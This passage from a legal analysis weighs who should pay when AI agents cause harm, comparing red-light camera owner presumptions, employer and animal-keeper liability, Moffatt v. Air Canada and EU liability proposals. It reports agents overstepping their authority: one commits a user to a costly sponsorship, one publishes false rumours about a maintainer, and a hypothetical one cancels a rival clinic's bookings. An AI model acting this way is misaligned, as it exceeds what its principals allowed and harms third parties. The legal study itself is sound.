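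Florida drivers have also sued over cameras on school buses and in school speed zones. *Lawsuits over school bus and school speed zone camera tickets face setbacks* (LaGrone, 2026) describes a series of dismissals and delays. In November a judge allowed a school-bus suit from Hillsborough County to proceed, but that suit concerns how officials handle drivers' appeals (LaGrone, 2026, *Judge allows Hillsborough school bus camera lawsuit to proceed*).

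### Minnesota and the conflict with state law

Minnesota's Supreme Court stopped Minneapolis's red-light cameras in 2007 without deciding the constitutional question. In *State v. Kuhlman*, Hanson (2007) called the issue of whether the state's traffic code overrode the city's ordinance "very narrow". The ruling is usually described as a constitutional one, as in MPR News' *Supreme Court rules PhotoCop unconstitutional* (2007).

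The ordinance made the owner of a photographed car guilty of a petty misdemeanour and presumed that the owner had been driving. A camera photographed Daniel Kuhlman's car in August 2005, and he argued that the ordinance conflicted with state law and violated due process. The trial court dismissed the case because of the conflict with state law and did not decide the due process question. The higher courts affirmed the dismissal.

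Minnesota law required uniform traffic rules across the state, and it punished the driver for running a red light. Owners were liable only in limited circumstances, such as when their car passed a stopped school bus or when they knowingly let the driver break the law. Minneapolis had therefore created a new offence for owners. The city replied that it was enforcing the state's rule against drivers and using the presumption to identify them. This argument also failed, because Minnesota's rules of criminal procedure apply to petty misdemeanours and require the prosecution to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt. A city could not give defendants less protection than the state traffic code did.

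The decision rested partly on burden-shifting, but as a breach of Minnesota's procedural rules, not of the Constitution. Hanson left the legislature to weigh the city's safety arguments. Minneapolis dismissed all its pending citations that May, according to the Minnesota Judicial Branch's *City of Minneapolis Dismisses All Pending "Stop on Red" Citations*.

### Chicago makes the owner pay

Chicago avoided the problem by fining the owner $90 even when someone else was driving, so its ordinance makes no presumption about the driver. Owners are not liable if they show that they had sold the car or that the car or its plates had been stolen, and for many leased cars the fine goes to the lessee. The City of Chicago's *Red Light Camera Violation Defenses* also lists defences for cases such as emergency vehicles and funeral processions.

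Parveen Idris and other vehicle owners sued Chicago for fining them over what they said was somebody else's driving. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in *Idris v. City of Chicago, Ill.* (2009). Easterbrook wrote that a $90 fine did not infringe any fundamental right, so the ordinance needed only a rational basis, and he found several.

A camera reliably shows which car ran the light but is less likely to show who drove it. If owners could avoid the fine by blaming friends or children, the city would find it "essentially impossible" to prove them wrong. Owners who expect to pay will be more careful about lending their cars, and they can demand the money back from the driver. Easterbrook compared the fine with other penalties on people who may have done nothing wrong, including the eviction of public-housing tenants for their guests' misbehaviour, which the Supreme Court allowed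 in 2002.

Easterbrook conceded in the opinion that some owners have no control over the car. For example, a parent in California may own the car that a student drives in Chicago. He answered that a legislature may accept a rough fit between its rule and its purpose to keep the rule simple. *Lights, Camera . . . Ticket*, a law-journal comment on the case, predicted that the decision would weaken later challenges under the Fourteenth Amendment. St. Louis still lost a case six years later, but its ordinance, unlike Chicago's, depended on who was driving.

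### Fairfax accepts a sworn denial

Virginia's red-light camera law makes the driver liable, so its cities need a presumption that the owner was driving. This presumption is unusually weak because an owner can defeat it by mailing the court an affidavit saying they were not driving, without naming the person who was.

In August 2017 a camera in the City of Fairfax recorded Tawana Jean Cooper's red sedan turning right on a red light at 18 miles per hour without stopping. Cooper never sent the affidavit, went to court without a lawyer and declined to testify, invoking the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. The officer who issued the ticket admitted not knowing who had been driving. Judge Randy Bellows of Virginia's Nineteenth Judicial Circuit nevertheless ordered Cooper to pay $50 and explained why in *City of Fairfax v. Tawana Jean Cooper* (2018).

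Bellows held that the penalty was civil. To decide this, a court asks what the legislature intended, and then whether the penalty is so punitive in practice that it is criminal whatever the legislature called it. Virginia's lawmakers had capped the penalty at $50, ruled out court costs, and kept violations off driving records and away from insurers. They had also barred the police from arresting an owner who ignored the mailed summons, and described the appeal as a civil proceeding. Bellows noted that courts had reached the same conclusion about red-light camera penalties in New Orleans and Rochester, New York.

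Bellows also thought that the ordinance would be valid even if the case were criminal, because it created only a permitted inference. Owners commonly drive their own cars, as an Oregon court had pointed out in *State v. Dahl* (2004), so it is reasonable to infer that the registered owner was driving. An owner who disputes the inference need only deny it under oath.

This second part is less convincing. Under the ordinance, proof of ownership "shall constitute" a rebuttable presumption, which sounds like an instruction rather than an invitation to infer. Bellows wrote that the burden of proof had stayed with the city and that an owner's failure to send an affidavit had no evidentiary significance. Yet the city won by proving only that Cooper owned the car. A judge in Missouri might have read the same words as a mandatory presumption. The finding that the penalty was civil is a firmer basis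 for the result. Like DeLuca's order, this is a trial court decision and does not bind other judges.

### What decided the cases

| City | Penalty | Basis of liability | What an owner who was not driving had to do | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minneapolis | Petty misdemeanour | Ownership, with a presumption that the owner drove | Name the driver | Invalid under state law |
| Chicago | $90 | Ownership | Pay, unless the car was stolen, sold or leased | Upheld |
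| St. Louis | $100 | Driving, presumed from ownership | Persuade the court | Unconstitutional |
| Fairfax | $50 | Driving, presumed from ownership | Swear to it | Upheld |
| Sunrise, Florida | $158 | Ownership with defences, or presumed driving | Name the driver and give their details | Ticket dismissed in one case |

Neither the size of the fine nor the harshness of the ordinance explains the outcomes. Chicago's and St. Louis's fines differ by only $10. Chicago's ordinance gives an innocent owner the least help of the five, yet it survived, while St. Louis's failed even though it let owners argue that they had not been driving.

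The rule in *Sandstrom* concerns the elements of an offence. If a law punishes people for driving through a red light, the prosecution must prove that they drove. Whether the owner was driving doesn't matter under a law that validly fines people for owning a car that went through one. The severer law can therefore be safer from constitutional challenge, although that looks perverse, and so Holmes's argument that a presumption is milder than outright liability does not carry over so easily to criminal cases.

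Where a law does presume that the owner drove, how easily the owner can rebut that presumption seems to matter a good deal. Virginia requires a short sworn statement, while Florida requires another person's name, address and date of birth. A lawyer at the Kissimmee hearing complained that owners have to "throw someone else under the bus". Even an owner willing to do that may not know who was driving if several people share the car.

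### Testing the analogy with AI agents

*Sandstrom* should not prevent the clinic's claim, because the clinic wants compensation from the dental practice and nobody is accusing the practice of an offence. The presumption of innocence protects individuals against the state, and there is no comparable reason to favour the practice over the clinic. The limits on civil presumptions from the railroad cases would still apply. If a state instead fined account holders for what their agents did, the camera cases would be directly relevant, and the state's lawyers would be wise to copy Chicago's drafting or Virginia's low cap.

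A wrong result in a damages case, however, costs much more. The clinic's $40,000 is about 250 times Florida's penalty and 800 times Virginia's. The judges in *Idris* and *Cooper* accepted some unfairness partly because so little money was at stake, so their reasoning less strongly supports a rule that could bankrupt a small business for something it did not do.

People are also more likely to use an easy rebuttal when more money is at stake. Orlando's $7 million equals about 44,000 penalties of $158, against 60,000 citations, so most owners apparently pay. A practice facing a $40,000 claim would certainly submit an affidavit if that were enough to rebut the presumption. It could truthfully swear that it had never told the agent to touch the clinic's bookings, and the clinic would then have to prove its case without the presumption. Easterbrook's worry about friends and children applies more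 strongly here, because the practice could blame software that nobody can cross-examine.

Florida's rule is a better model, since an owner who avoids liability must name someone else as the driver. Under a similar rule, the practice might have to name the vendor and hand over its contract, which would at least tell the clinic whom else to sue. But naming the vendor would settle less than naming a driver does, because only one person drives a car at a time, and that person is responsible for running the light. The practice, the vendor and the laboratory may all have contributed to the same cancellation. One account may also run several agents for different people at once.

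Red-light camera laws that presume anything about the owner presume only that the owner was driving. The photograph shows the violation, so nobody has to decide whether the owner lent the car carelessly. The clinic's booking records don't prove fault in this way. The camera cases therefore give some support to presuming that the agent was working for the account holder, but very little to presuming that the account holder was careless.

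Even the weaker presumption depends on finding the account. States require cars to carry license plates, keep a register of them and let cities search it. No public register connects an agent's actions to an account. AI companies keep customer records, but a victim may have to go to court to see them, and the name on an account may be false. A presumption against the account holder would not have helped Hugging Face in July until it had identified an account, and other victims will often have the same problem unless the law requires agents to carry some identifier.

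Theft is also harder to show. The owner of a stolen car notices that it is gone and calls the police, and the police report clears the owner in Florida, Virginia and Chicago. If a thief copies the password to the practice's account, the practice still has its account and may not learn of the theft until the clinic's lawyer writes. If a law accepted only theft reports made before the harm, as Virginia's does for stolen cars, many account holders could not use this defense because they would not have known of the theft in time.

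The analogy is stronger for deterrence. Car owners decide who can borrow their cars, and account holders decide what to connect an agent to and what it may change. Both can often put pressure on whoever was at fault, although a dental practice has less influence over its software supplier than a parent has over a teenager who borrows the car.

A camera ticket also leaves part of the clinic's problem unsolved, because the fine goes to the government. If the borrowed car had hit a pedestrian at the same junction, the pedestrian would get none of the owner's $158 and would need another rule to make the owner pay for the injury.

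## Liability for employees, borrowed vehicles and animals

Under section 388 of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law, a car's owner is liable, along with the driver, for the negligence of anyone who drives it with permission, even if the owner was careful in lending it. This is vicarious liability, or liability for someone else's wrong. Employers are also vicariously liable for their employees, and a related rule applies to people who keep animals. Each of these rules could be a model for a rule on AI agents.

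A pedestrian can seldom prove what a car's owner said to its driver, so New York's courts presume that the owner gave permission once the pedestrian proves ownership. Under *Murdza v. Zimmerman*, a 2003 decision of the state's highest court, only substantial evidence rebuts this presumption, and an owner's denial alone is often not enough to end the case before trial. The pedestrian must still prove that the driver was careless.

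Applied to AI agents, this rule would presume that the dental practice had permitted the agent to use its account. That would help a claimant when the account holder blamed an unknown intruder. It would not help the clinic much, because the practice admits using the agent and denies only having been careless.

Florida reaches a similar result without a presumption. Since 1920 its courts have treated cars as "dangerous instrumentalities", and an owner who voluntarily hands one over is liable for the driver's negligence. In *Susco Car Rental System v. Leonard* (1959), a rental company's contract had restricted who could drive the car. The Florida Supreme Court held that this was no defence against an injured stranger, and that only something close to theft would free the owner from liability. By the same reasoning, a deployer could not escape liability by showing that its AI agent had exceeded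 its permissions.

Florida's legislature has since capped the liability of individuals who lend their cars at $100,000 for one person's injuries, plus up to $500,000 for economic losses if the driver has little or no insurance. The courts extended the doctrine to golf carts in 1984, but golf carts can run people over much as cars can, so extending it to a scheduling agent would be a far bigger step.

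### Rental companies and the Graves Amendment

Owner liability was expensive for large car rental companies, and Congress limited it in 2005 through the Graves Amendment. A business that rents or leases motor vehicles is no longer liable under state law merely because it owns the vehicle, as long as the business itself committed no negligence or criminal wrongdoing. States can still require the vehicles to carry insurance.

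The vendor in the clinic's case rents out agents in much the same way. The Graves Amendment covers only motor vehicles, so the vendor could not rely on it, but software companies might ask Congress for an equivalent. A close copy would stop courts from holding the vendor liable simply because it owned the agent. The vendor would still be liable for its own carelessness, such as renting out an agent with no limits on whose bookings it could change.

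Even that protection is harder to justify for agents than for cars. A rental company loses control when the customer drives away, whereas a vendor often keeps running the agent, can change its software quickly and may be able to see what it is doing. People injured by rented cars can also usually claim on compulsory insurance, which has no general equivalent for AI agents.

### Employees and errands of their own

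Employers are liable for their employees' wrongs under respondeat superior, Latin for "let the superior answer". The modern American version is section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the common law reproduced in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006).

The claimant must first show that the wrongdoer was an employee, meaning someone whose employer controls, or has the right to control, how they work. A business usually controls only the result of an independent contractor's work, and is generally not liable for how the contractor does it. The claimant must also show that the employee committed a tort, such as negligence. The employer is liable for the employee's negligence, not its own, as Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* explains, so careful hiring and training are no defence.

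Finally, the employee must have been acting within the scope of employment. That covers assigned work and any other conduct under the employer's control, but not an independent errand run with no intention of serving the employer. Lawyers call such an errand a "frolic" and a minor deviation a "detour". In *Engler v. Gulf Interstate*, the Arizona Supreme Court adopted section 7.07 and held that an employer was not liable when an employee on a long assignment away from home hit a motorcyclist after dinner at a restaurant.

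An employee who disobeys orders can still be acting within the scope of employment. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and caused a collision. The company had told its drivers not to obstruct other buses, but it was still liable because the driver had been competing for passengers on its behalf. A receptionist who cancelled the clinic's bookings to win patients for the dental practice would be in much the same position.

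### The German employer's defence

German employers have a defence that American employers lack. Under section 831 of the Civil Code, translated in LawEuro's *German Civil Code (BGB)*, a person who uses someone else to perform a task must pay for damage that the helper unlawfully causes in carrying it out. The employer avoids liability by proving either that they took reasonable care in selecting the helper and, where relevant, in providing equipment and managing the work, or that such care would not have prevented the damage.

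Section 831 of the German Civil Code (BGB) presumes both that the employer was careless and that the carelessness caused the damage. The employer can rebut either presumption (Bezzenberger 2005, *§ 831 I BGB Schadensersatz-Haftung für Verrichtungsgehilfen*). The presumptions apply only if the victim shows that the helper worked under the employer's instructions and did the damage in carrying out the task. Rüfner (2012), in *§ 831 BGB und die Haftung für Hilfspersonen / Tatbestände der Gefährdungshaftung*, contrasts this with damage done merely on the occasion of the task. A decorator who drops a ladder on a visitor does the damage in carrying out the task, but stealing the visitor's wallet probably isn't part of it.

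If German law extended section 831 to AI agents, the dental practice could realistically avoid liability by showing that it had compared vendors, limited the agent's access and read its activity reports. If the court remained unsure, the practice would lose, as under Morgan's rule. An American employer with equally good evidence that it had supervised a receptionist carefully would still owe the $40,000.

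Section 831 also applies to anyone who takes over these duties by contract. A vendor that configures and monitors the agent for the practice might therefore have to prove that it took due care.

The defence leaves some victims without compensation, and German courts have often avoided it by finding a contract between the victim and the employer. Under section 278, a party to a contract is liable for the fault of the people it uses to perform the contract, even if it selected them carefully. A victim who has no contract with the employer, such as the clinic, cannot rely on this rule.

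### Whether an AI agent can commit a wrong

Respondeat superior requires a tort by the employee, but an AI agent is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty of care. On a strict reading, it commits no tort when it cancels the clinic's bookings, so the practice has nothing to be vicariously liable for. *Law-Following AI* (2025) avoids this problem by referring to actions agents might take that "would be illegal if performed by humans".

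The Restatement also defines agency as a relationship between persons, both of whom must consent to it. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that the analogy with vicarious liability fails partly for this reason, and that companies could benefit from autonomous systems while the systems' autonomy shields them from liability. This describes the obstacle fairly but is not a strong reason to keep it, because consent and loyalty mainly concern what agents and principals owe each other and matter little to someone injured by a careless bus driver.

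*Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) suggests that respondeat superior, the rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, could plausibly extend to AI agents acting for designers or users. Huberman would treat autonomous machines as legal agents without making them legal persons, so that their deployers would be vicariously liable for the harm these machines cause.

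Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose judging an AI agent's conduct by an objective standard, such as reasonable care, as courts already do with people. Where a claim depends on intention, Ayres and Balkin would presume that the AI system intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The people and companies using the system would be responsible and could not lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. Lim and Morgan (2024), in *Tort Law and AI*, similarly argue that new technology should not weaken victims' rights when it replaces existing ways of working.

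This test would help the clinic a good deal. A reasonable receptionist does not cancel another business's appointments, so the practice would have to pay if its agent did. It could not avoid paying by showing that the agent makes fewer mistakes than its receptionists did, but it would still benefit from using a safer agent. If its receptionists used to cancel ten bookings a year by mistake and the agent cancels one, the practice would pay for one mistake instead of ten.

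However, Ayres and Balkin compare a chatbot that accuses someone of invented crimes to a defective product rather than a careless journalist. The designers would then be liable if they had been negligent in designing or training the model. If courts treated the scheduling agent this way, the clinic would again have to find out what the vendor or the laboratory did wrong. Comparing the agent to a human is better for victims, and it works best for tasks such as booking and driving, where a court knows what competent people do.

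The problem is smaller in German law. Section 831 requires the helper's act to be unlawful but, as Rüfner notes, the helper need not be at fault. To apply the section to software, a German court would not have to decide whether software can be careless, but it would still have to overcome the requirement that the helper be a person.

### Employee's errand or faulty tool

Even if an agent's conduct can count as a wrong, the practice might argue that it should not be liable for this one, since nobody told the agent to touch the clinic's bookings. It could point out that an employer is not liable for what an employee does while off on private business, and that a driver whose brakes fail without warning is not negligent, though the manufacturer may be liable.

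Lior rejects the comparison with an employee's personal errand. People create AI agents to carry out tasks, and the agents have no private business of their own, so the principal is liable for the harm they cause even when they depart from the task. Agents also have no money, and respondeat superior exists partly to protect victims from wrongdoers who cannot pay.

In Lior's view, the principal is whoever had the most power to affect the agent's actions through monitoring, supervision and guidance. This will often be the designer or manufacturer early in an agent's development, and more often the operator or owner as agents become more widely used. If several parties qualify, the victim can recover the whole loss from any of them.

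*Acting with AI* takes nearly the opposite view. If an agent replaces the user's goal with another without asking, the paper calls this a "computational frolic". The user would not be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. Its example is a companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm. If the agent keeps the user's goal but pursues it by means the user never approved, the paper compares it to an independent contractor. The user would generally not be liable for that choice, but the developer or deployer might be, for failing to constrain the agent.

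The paper applies the contractor comparison to an incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman could not afford that and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

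A human assistant might have been personally liable for such a deal. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), agents have implied authority to do what they reasonably understand a task to require, but are personally liable for what they do beyond their authority. An AI agent has no assets, so someone else has to bear the loss.

The cancelled bookings are probably a case of unauthorised means, because patients who lose appointments at the clinic may book at the practice instead. Under the approach in *Acting with AI*, the practice would generally not be liable unless it had controlled or knowingly approved the agent's actions. Under Lior's approach, the lack of authorisation would be no defence, though the practice could still argue that the vendor was the real principal.

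Lior's treatment of departures is closer to employment law. In *Limpus*, the company had to pay for the acts of a driver who also served it by forbidden means. *Acting with AI* reaches a different result because it treats the user as the client of a contractor. This seems fair when the user is a consumer who buys a finished product and cannot change how it works, but less fair when the user is a business that sets the agent's permissions and can watch what it does. The paper's test also depends on a log of what the user and agent did, and the clinic does not have that log. It would be fairer if the practice had to produce the log before using the defence.

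### Pets and working animals

Animals cannot commit torts either, so the law makes their keepers liable directly. In American common law, keepers of wild animals are strictly liable for the harm those animals typically do. Keepers of domestic animals are strictly liable only if they knew or had reason to know that their animal was unusually dangerous, although many states have dropped this requirement for dog bites.

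The knowledge requirement has some appeal for AI agents. A deployer that had already seen its agent alter a stranger's records would be strictly liable the next time. But unlike dogs, thousands of agents may run on the same model and share its faults, so one agent's behaviour may be evidence about the others. Courts would have to decide whether a published report about one agent gave every deployer of that model reason to know of the fault.

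Section 833 of the German Civil Code makes an animal's keeper liable, regardless of fault, if the animal kills or injures someone or damages property. The keeper of a domestic animal that serves their occupation, business or subsistence, such as a farmer's working sheepdog, can escape liability by proving that they supervised it carefully or that careful supervision would not have prevented the damage. This defence is not available for family pets. Section 834 gives a similar defence to someone who takes over an animal's supervision by contract.

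Applied to AI agents, section 833 would make Andrew, the man who wanted a place in a gym class, strictly liable, but would let the dental practice defend itself. That seems backwards. A smallholder may depend on a few animals to make a living, but most businesses that profit from AI agents are better able than Andrew to insure against the harm. A distinction based on what the agent can reach, such as bank accounts or other people's records, would make more sense. The clinic would probably get nothing under either rule in section 833, because neither covers purely financial loss.

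Lior objects to comparing AI systems with animals at all, arguing in an earlier article, *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), that AI systems, unlike animals, can evolve and improve and are made by people to carry out commands. Sheepdogs also learn and follow commands, so this objection is weaker for working animals than for pets.

### The canine agentic framework

Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, compare AI systems to dogs and their wild relatives. Their "canine agentic framework" classifies systems by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated" they are, meaning how far a person or organisation controls them and can be held accountable in court. The examples below come from Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, and the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026).

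| | Somebody is accountable | Nobody is clearly accountable |
|---|---|---|
| **Lower risk** | Pomeranian: New York City's chatbot for business owners, which gave wrong legal advice | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of developers copy and modify |
| **Higher risk** | Pit bull: a system that helps decide which emergency patients to treat first | Wolf: an agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet |

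A person hurt by a Pomeranian or a pit bull can sue the dog's owner, though pit bulls need closer regulation. Foxes and wolves have no obvious owner to sue. Weinstock told the Harvard Gazette that AI agents could also end up without an obvious owner if thousands of them delegate work to one another until nobody can connect the harm to a person. The same could happen if people leave agents running after their task is over, and Weinstock likened these agents to stray dogs.

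The framework is less convincing about ownership than about risk, because some of the agents it compares to wild animals had owners. In the interview, Weinstock's example of a fox is a coding agent that spread false rumours about a software maintainer who had rejected its code. But according to *Acting with AI*, the agent's operator reportedly gave it broad freedom to fix bugs and write blog posts, and did not review the attack before it appeared. Farrar describes the July break-in at Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario, although OpenAI disclosed within days that the models were its own.

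An AI agent whose account holder has lost control of it is more like an escaped animal than one that never had a keeper. At common law, the keeper of a captive wolf is strictly liable if it escapes and bites someone, however carefully the keeper confined it. A presumption against the account holder could likewise apply despite the loss of control. It would fail only if there were no genuine account holder, for example if an agent had opened accounts under false names and was paying for its own computing.

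Weinstock also suggests that agents carry the equivalent of a dog collar, identifying their owner. A bank's website could turn away any agent without one, and an online shop could let agents browse but not buy. This would be more useful to the clinic than the four categories, because if its booking system had admitted only identified agents, the clinic would have known whose agent was cancelling the appointments.

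For agents that nobody controls, Weinstock raises the possibility of legal personhood, perhaps modelled on incorporation, so that victims could sue the agent itself. That would achieve little unless the agent had assets or insurance. Lior notes in an earlier article that entities given legal obligations tend to gain rights too. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that attributing an agent's conduct to people or companies can provide the practical benefits of personhood.

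### Output as the company's own statement

Some courts have treated software's output as the company's own, which avoids the question of whether software can commit a wrong. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly indicated that customers could apply for the discount after they had travelled. Air Canada refused to give the discount and argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

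The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, rejected the argument and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages. It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal did not need to rely on vicarious liability because it found that the airline itself had been negligent.

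Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that a German court held Google liable in June 2026 for the AI summaries in its search results. The court did not accept that users could check the answers themselves, or that they generally knew not to trust AI blindly. It called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier, a security expert, also argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, because companies could otherwise escape liability by replacing their staff with software.

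Air Canada's argument would now fare badly in California too. Under a state law, AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot rely on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence. According to *Acting with AI*, the law does not settle how to divide responsibility between the user and the developer.

The clinic could cite *Moffatt* and the Google ruling, but its case is harder. Moffatt got the wrong answer on Air Canada's own website, and Google published the summaries in its own search results. The agent that cancelled the clinic's bookings was a vendor's product, running on an AI laboratory's model in a dental practice's account. The vendor, the laboratory and the dental practice could each argue that the agent was part of someone else's business.

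## Presumptions of fault, defect and causation in AI liability law

If a statute presumed both that the dental practice was careless and that its carelessness caused the clinic's loss, the clinic would have little left to prove. A weaker statute could presume only the causal link, leaving the clinic to prove carelessness, or it could make carelessness irrelevant and presume that the agent was defective. The European Union's institutions have drafted all three kinds of rule since 2020. Only the presumption of defect has become law, in a directive on defective products that applies from December 9, 2026, and it probably wouldn't help the clinic.

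### The European Parliament's 2020 proposal

The broadest presumption is in Article 8 of a draft regulation attached to the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution asking the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose such a law. Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. However, Parliament generally cannot initiate EU legislation, and the Commission's proposal two years later was narrower.

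The draft listed high-risk AI systems. Their operators would be strictly liable for up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for other losses, and would have to carry insurance. Article 8 covered all other systems, probably including a dental scheduling agent. It kept liability based on fault but required operators to prove that they were not at fault.

The draft defined two kinds of operator. The "frontend operator" had some control over the system's risks and benefited from its operation, which fits the dental practice well. The "backend operator" continuously defined the system's features and provided data and essential support, as the vendor might. The draft covered backend operators unless product liability law already did.

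To trigger the presumption, the clinic would have to prove that the practice operated the agent and that the agent caused the harm. The practice would then have to prove that the harm "was caused without his or her fault". That wording seems to cover both carelessness and its connection to the harm, as section 831 of the German Civil Code does for employers. It also puts the burden of persuasion on the operator, as Morgan recommended.

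The practice could rebut the presumption by proving either that somebody had activated the agent without the practice's knowledge, although it had taken all reasonable and necessary measures to prevent this, or that it had exercised due diligence. For due diligence, it would have to show that it had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed updates. Force majeure was also a defence, but the practice could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent had acted autonomously.

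The draft's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law, would have made due diligence easier to prove. A court would presume that an operator had chosen its system carefully if the system was certified. It would presume careful operation if the operator monitored the system regularly and reported irregularities to the manufacturer, and careful maintenance if the operator installed every available update. A well-organised dental practice could therefore use a certificate and some records to prove most of what it needed to rebut the presumption against it. The recitals offered no similar presumption for putting the system into operation properly, so a court could still ask why a dental scheduling agent had access to another clinic's bookings.

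Article 8 was much harsher where a third party had tampered with how the system worked. If the third party could not be traced or could not pay, the operator had to pay compensation, apparently however careful it had been. This fits awkwardly with the defence for unauthorised activation. The practice might escape liability if a thief copied its password and started the agent, but it would owe the clinic $40,000 if a hacker altered the agent's instructions and could not be traced. The difference in outcome is hard to justify, since the practice may have been equally careful in both cases.

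The Parliament recognised that operators might lack the evidence to defend themselves. The producer of the system had to cooperate with both sides and give them information, to the extent the size of the claim warranted. That would help a practice that needed the vendor's records, though the vendor might not consider a $40,000 claim worth much effort.

Besides injury and property damage, the draft covered "significant immaterial harm" that led to a verifiable economic loss. The recitals described this harm as an impairment of someone's "personal interests", so it is uncertain whether a company could claim for lost bookings under this heading.

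### The AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, left claimants with more to prove. Under the articles in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, a court would presume the defendant's fault only if the defendant had disobeyed an order about evidence. Otherwise, according to the European Parliament's summary of the proposal, the claimant would have to prove fault under the applicable law.

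Article 3 dealt with evidence about high-risk systems, as defined in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. A person considering a claim could ask the system's provider or user for relevant evidence. If the provider or user refused, the person could ask a court to order disclosure, as long as there was enough evidence to make the claim plausible. If a defendant in a damages case disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence, the court had to presume that the defendant had breached the duty of care at issue. The defendant could rebut this presumption by proving that it had complied with the duty.

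Article 4 divided causation into two links, one from the defendant's fault to the AI system's behaviour and another from that behaviour to the damage. The claimant had to prove the link to the damage. The court would presume the link from fault to behaviour if the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the behaviour and was a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent such damage.

Suppose the vendor's instructions tell customers to limit the agent to their own calendars, and the dental practice skips this step. If the clinic proved that skipping it breached such a duty, the court could presume that the missing limit led to the cancellations. The practice might rebut the presumption by showing that the agent reached the clinic's bookings by a route the limit would not have blocked.

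For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption in Article 4 applied only if the court considered it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the causal link. For high-risk systems, a defendant could avoid the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to the necessary evidence and expertise.

People who used AI for personal purposes had more protection, facing the presumption only if they had materially interfered with the system's operating conditions or had failed to set those conditions when required and able to. Andrew, who wanted a place in a gym class, could set them because he ran the agent framework himself, but it is unclear what would have required him to.

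The directive would have done little for the clinic. A dental scheduling agent is probably not high-risk, so Article 3 would not have entitled the clinic to any documents or a presumption of fault. The clinic would have had to prove carelessness from its booking records alone.

### The withdrawal and the calls for a new law

The proposal made slow progress. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the Commission updated the text in July 2024 to match the AI Act. That September, a study by the Parliament's research service recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI and turning it into a regulation on software liability.

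Instead, the Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It promised to assess whether to make another proposal or take a different approach, according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. In May, the Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. The formal notice of withdrawal appeared on October 6, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

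The February announcement followed a summit in Paris at which the US vice president, JD Vance, criticised the EU's approach to AI. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The Commission's later account supports the second point. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the Parliament in October 2026 that there had been "big reluctance" in the Council, which represents national governments.

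Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave another reason for the withdrawal, arguing that the directive would have led to fragmented national rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). The directive did let member states adopt rules more favourable to claimants. But without it, each country applies its own negligence law, which is hardly less fragmented. Her objection is a better argument for a regulation, the form the Parliament had wanted in 2020, because a regulation would apply directly in every member state.

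The agent incidents of 2026 reopened the debate. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, said in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of the European Parliament saw gaps in the law. In their view, European people and businesses are not fully protected when large AI companies' experiments cause harm.

Parliament debated this on October 22. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called withdrawing the directive "a big mistake" and asked for it back. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Síkela pointed to the AI Act and the new directive on defective products (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

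The AI Act does little for victims. Brando Benifei, one of its lead negotiators, pointed out that its fines can punish a company without compensating anyone, and that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation. Reviving the AI Liability Directive proposed in 2022 would only partly solve these problems, because it offered claimants much more help in proving causation than fault.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes at home, for which the manufacturer has to pay. The comparison is politically effective, but EU law already covers a similar case because the new directive treats software as a product. The law leaves a wider gap for businesses that lose money. Van Sparrentak also wants liability rules for the testing and development of AI, which would be more relevant to a case like the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam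 Altman, has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, Stanciuc reported.

### The Product Liability Directive

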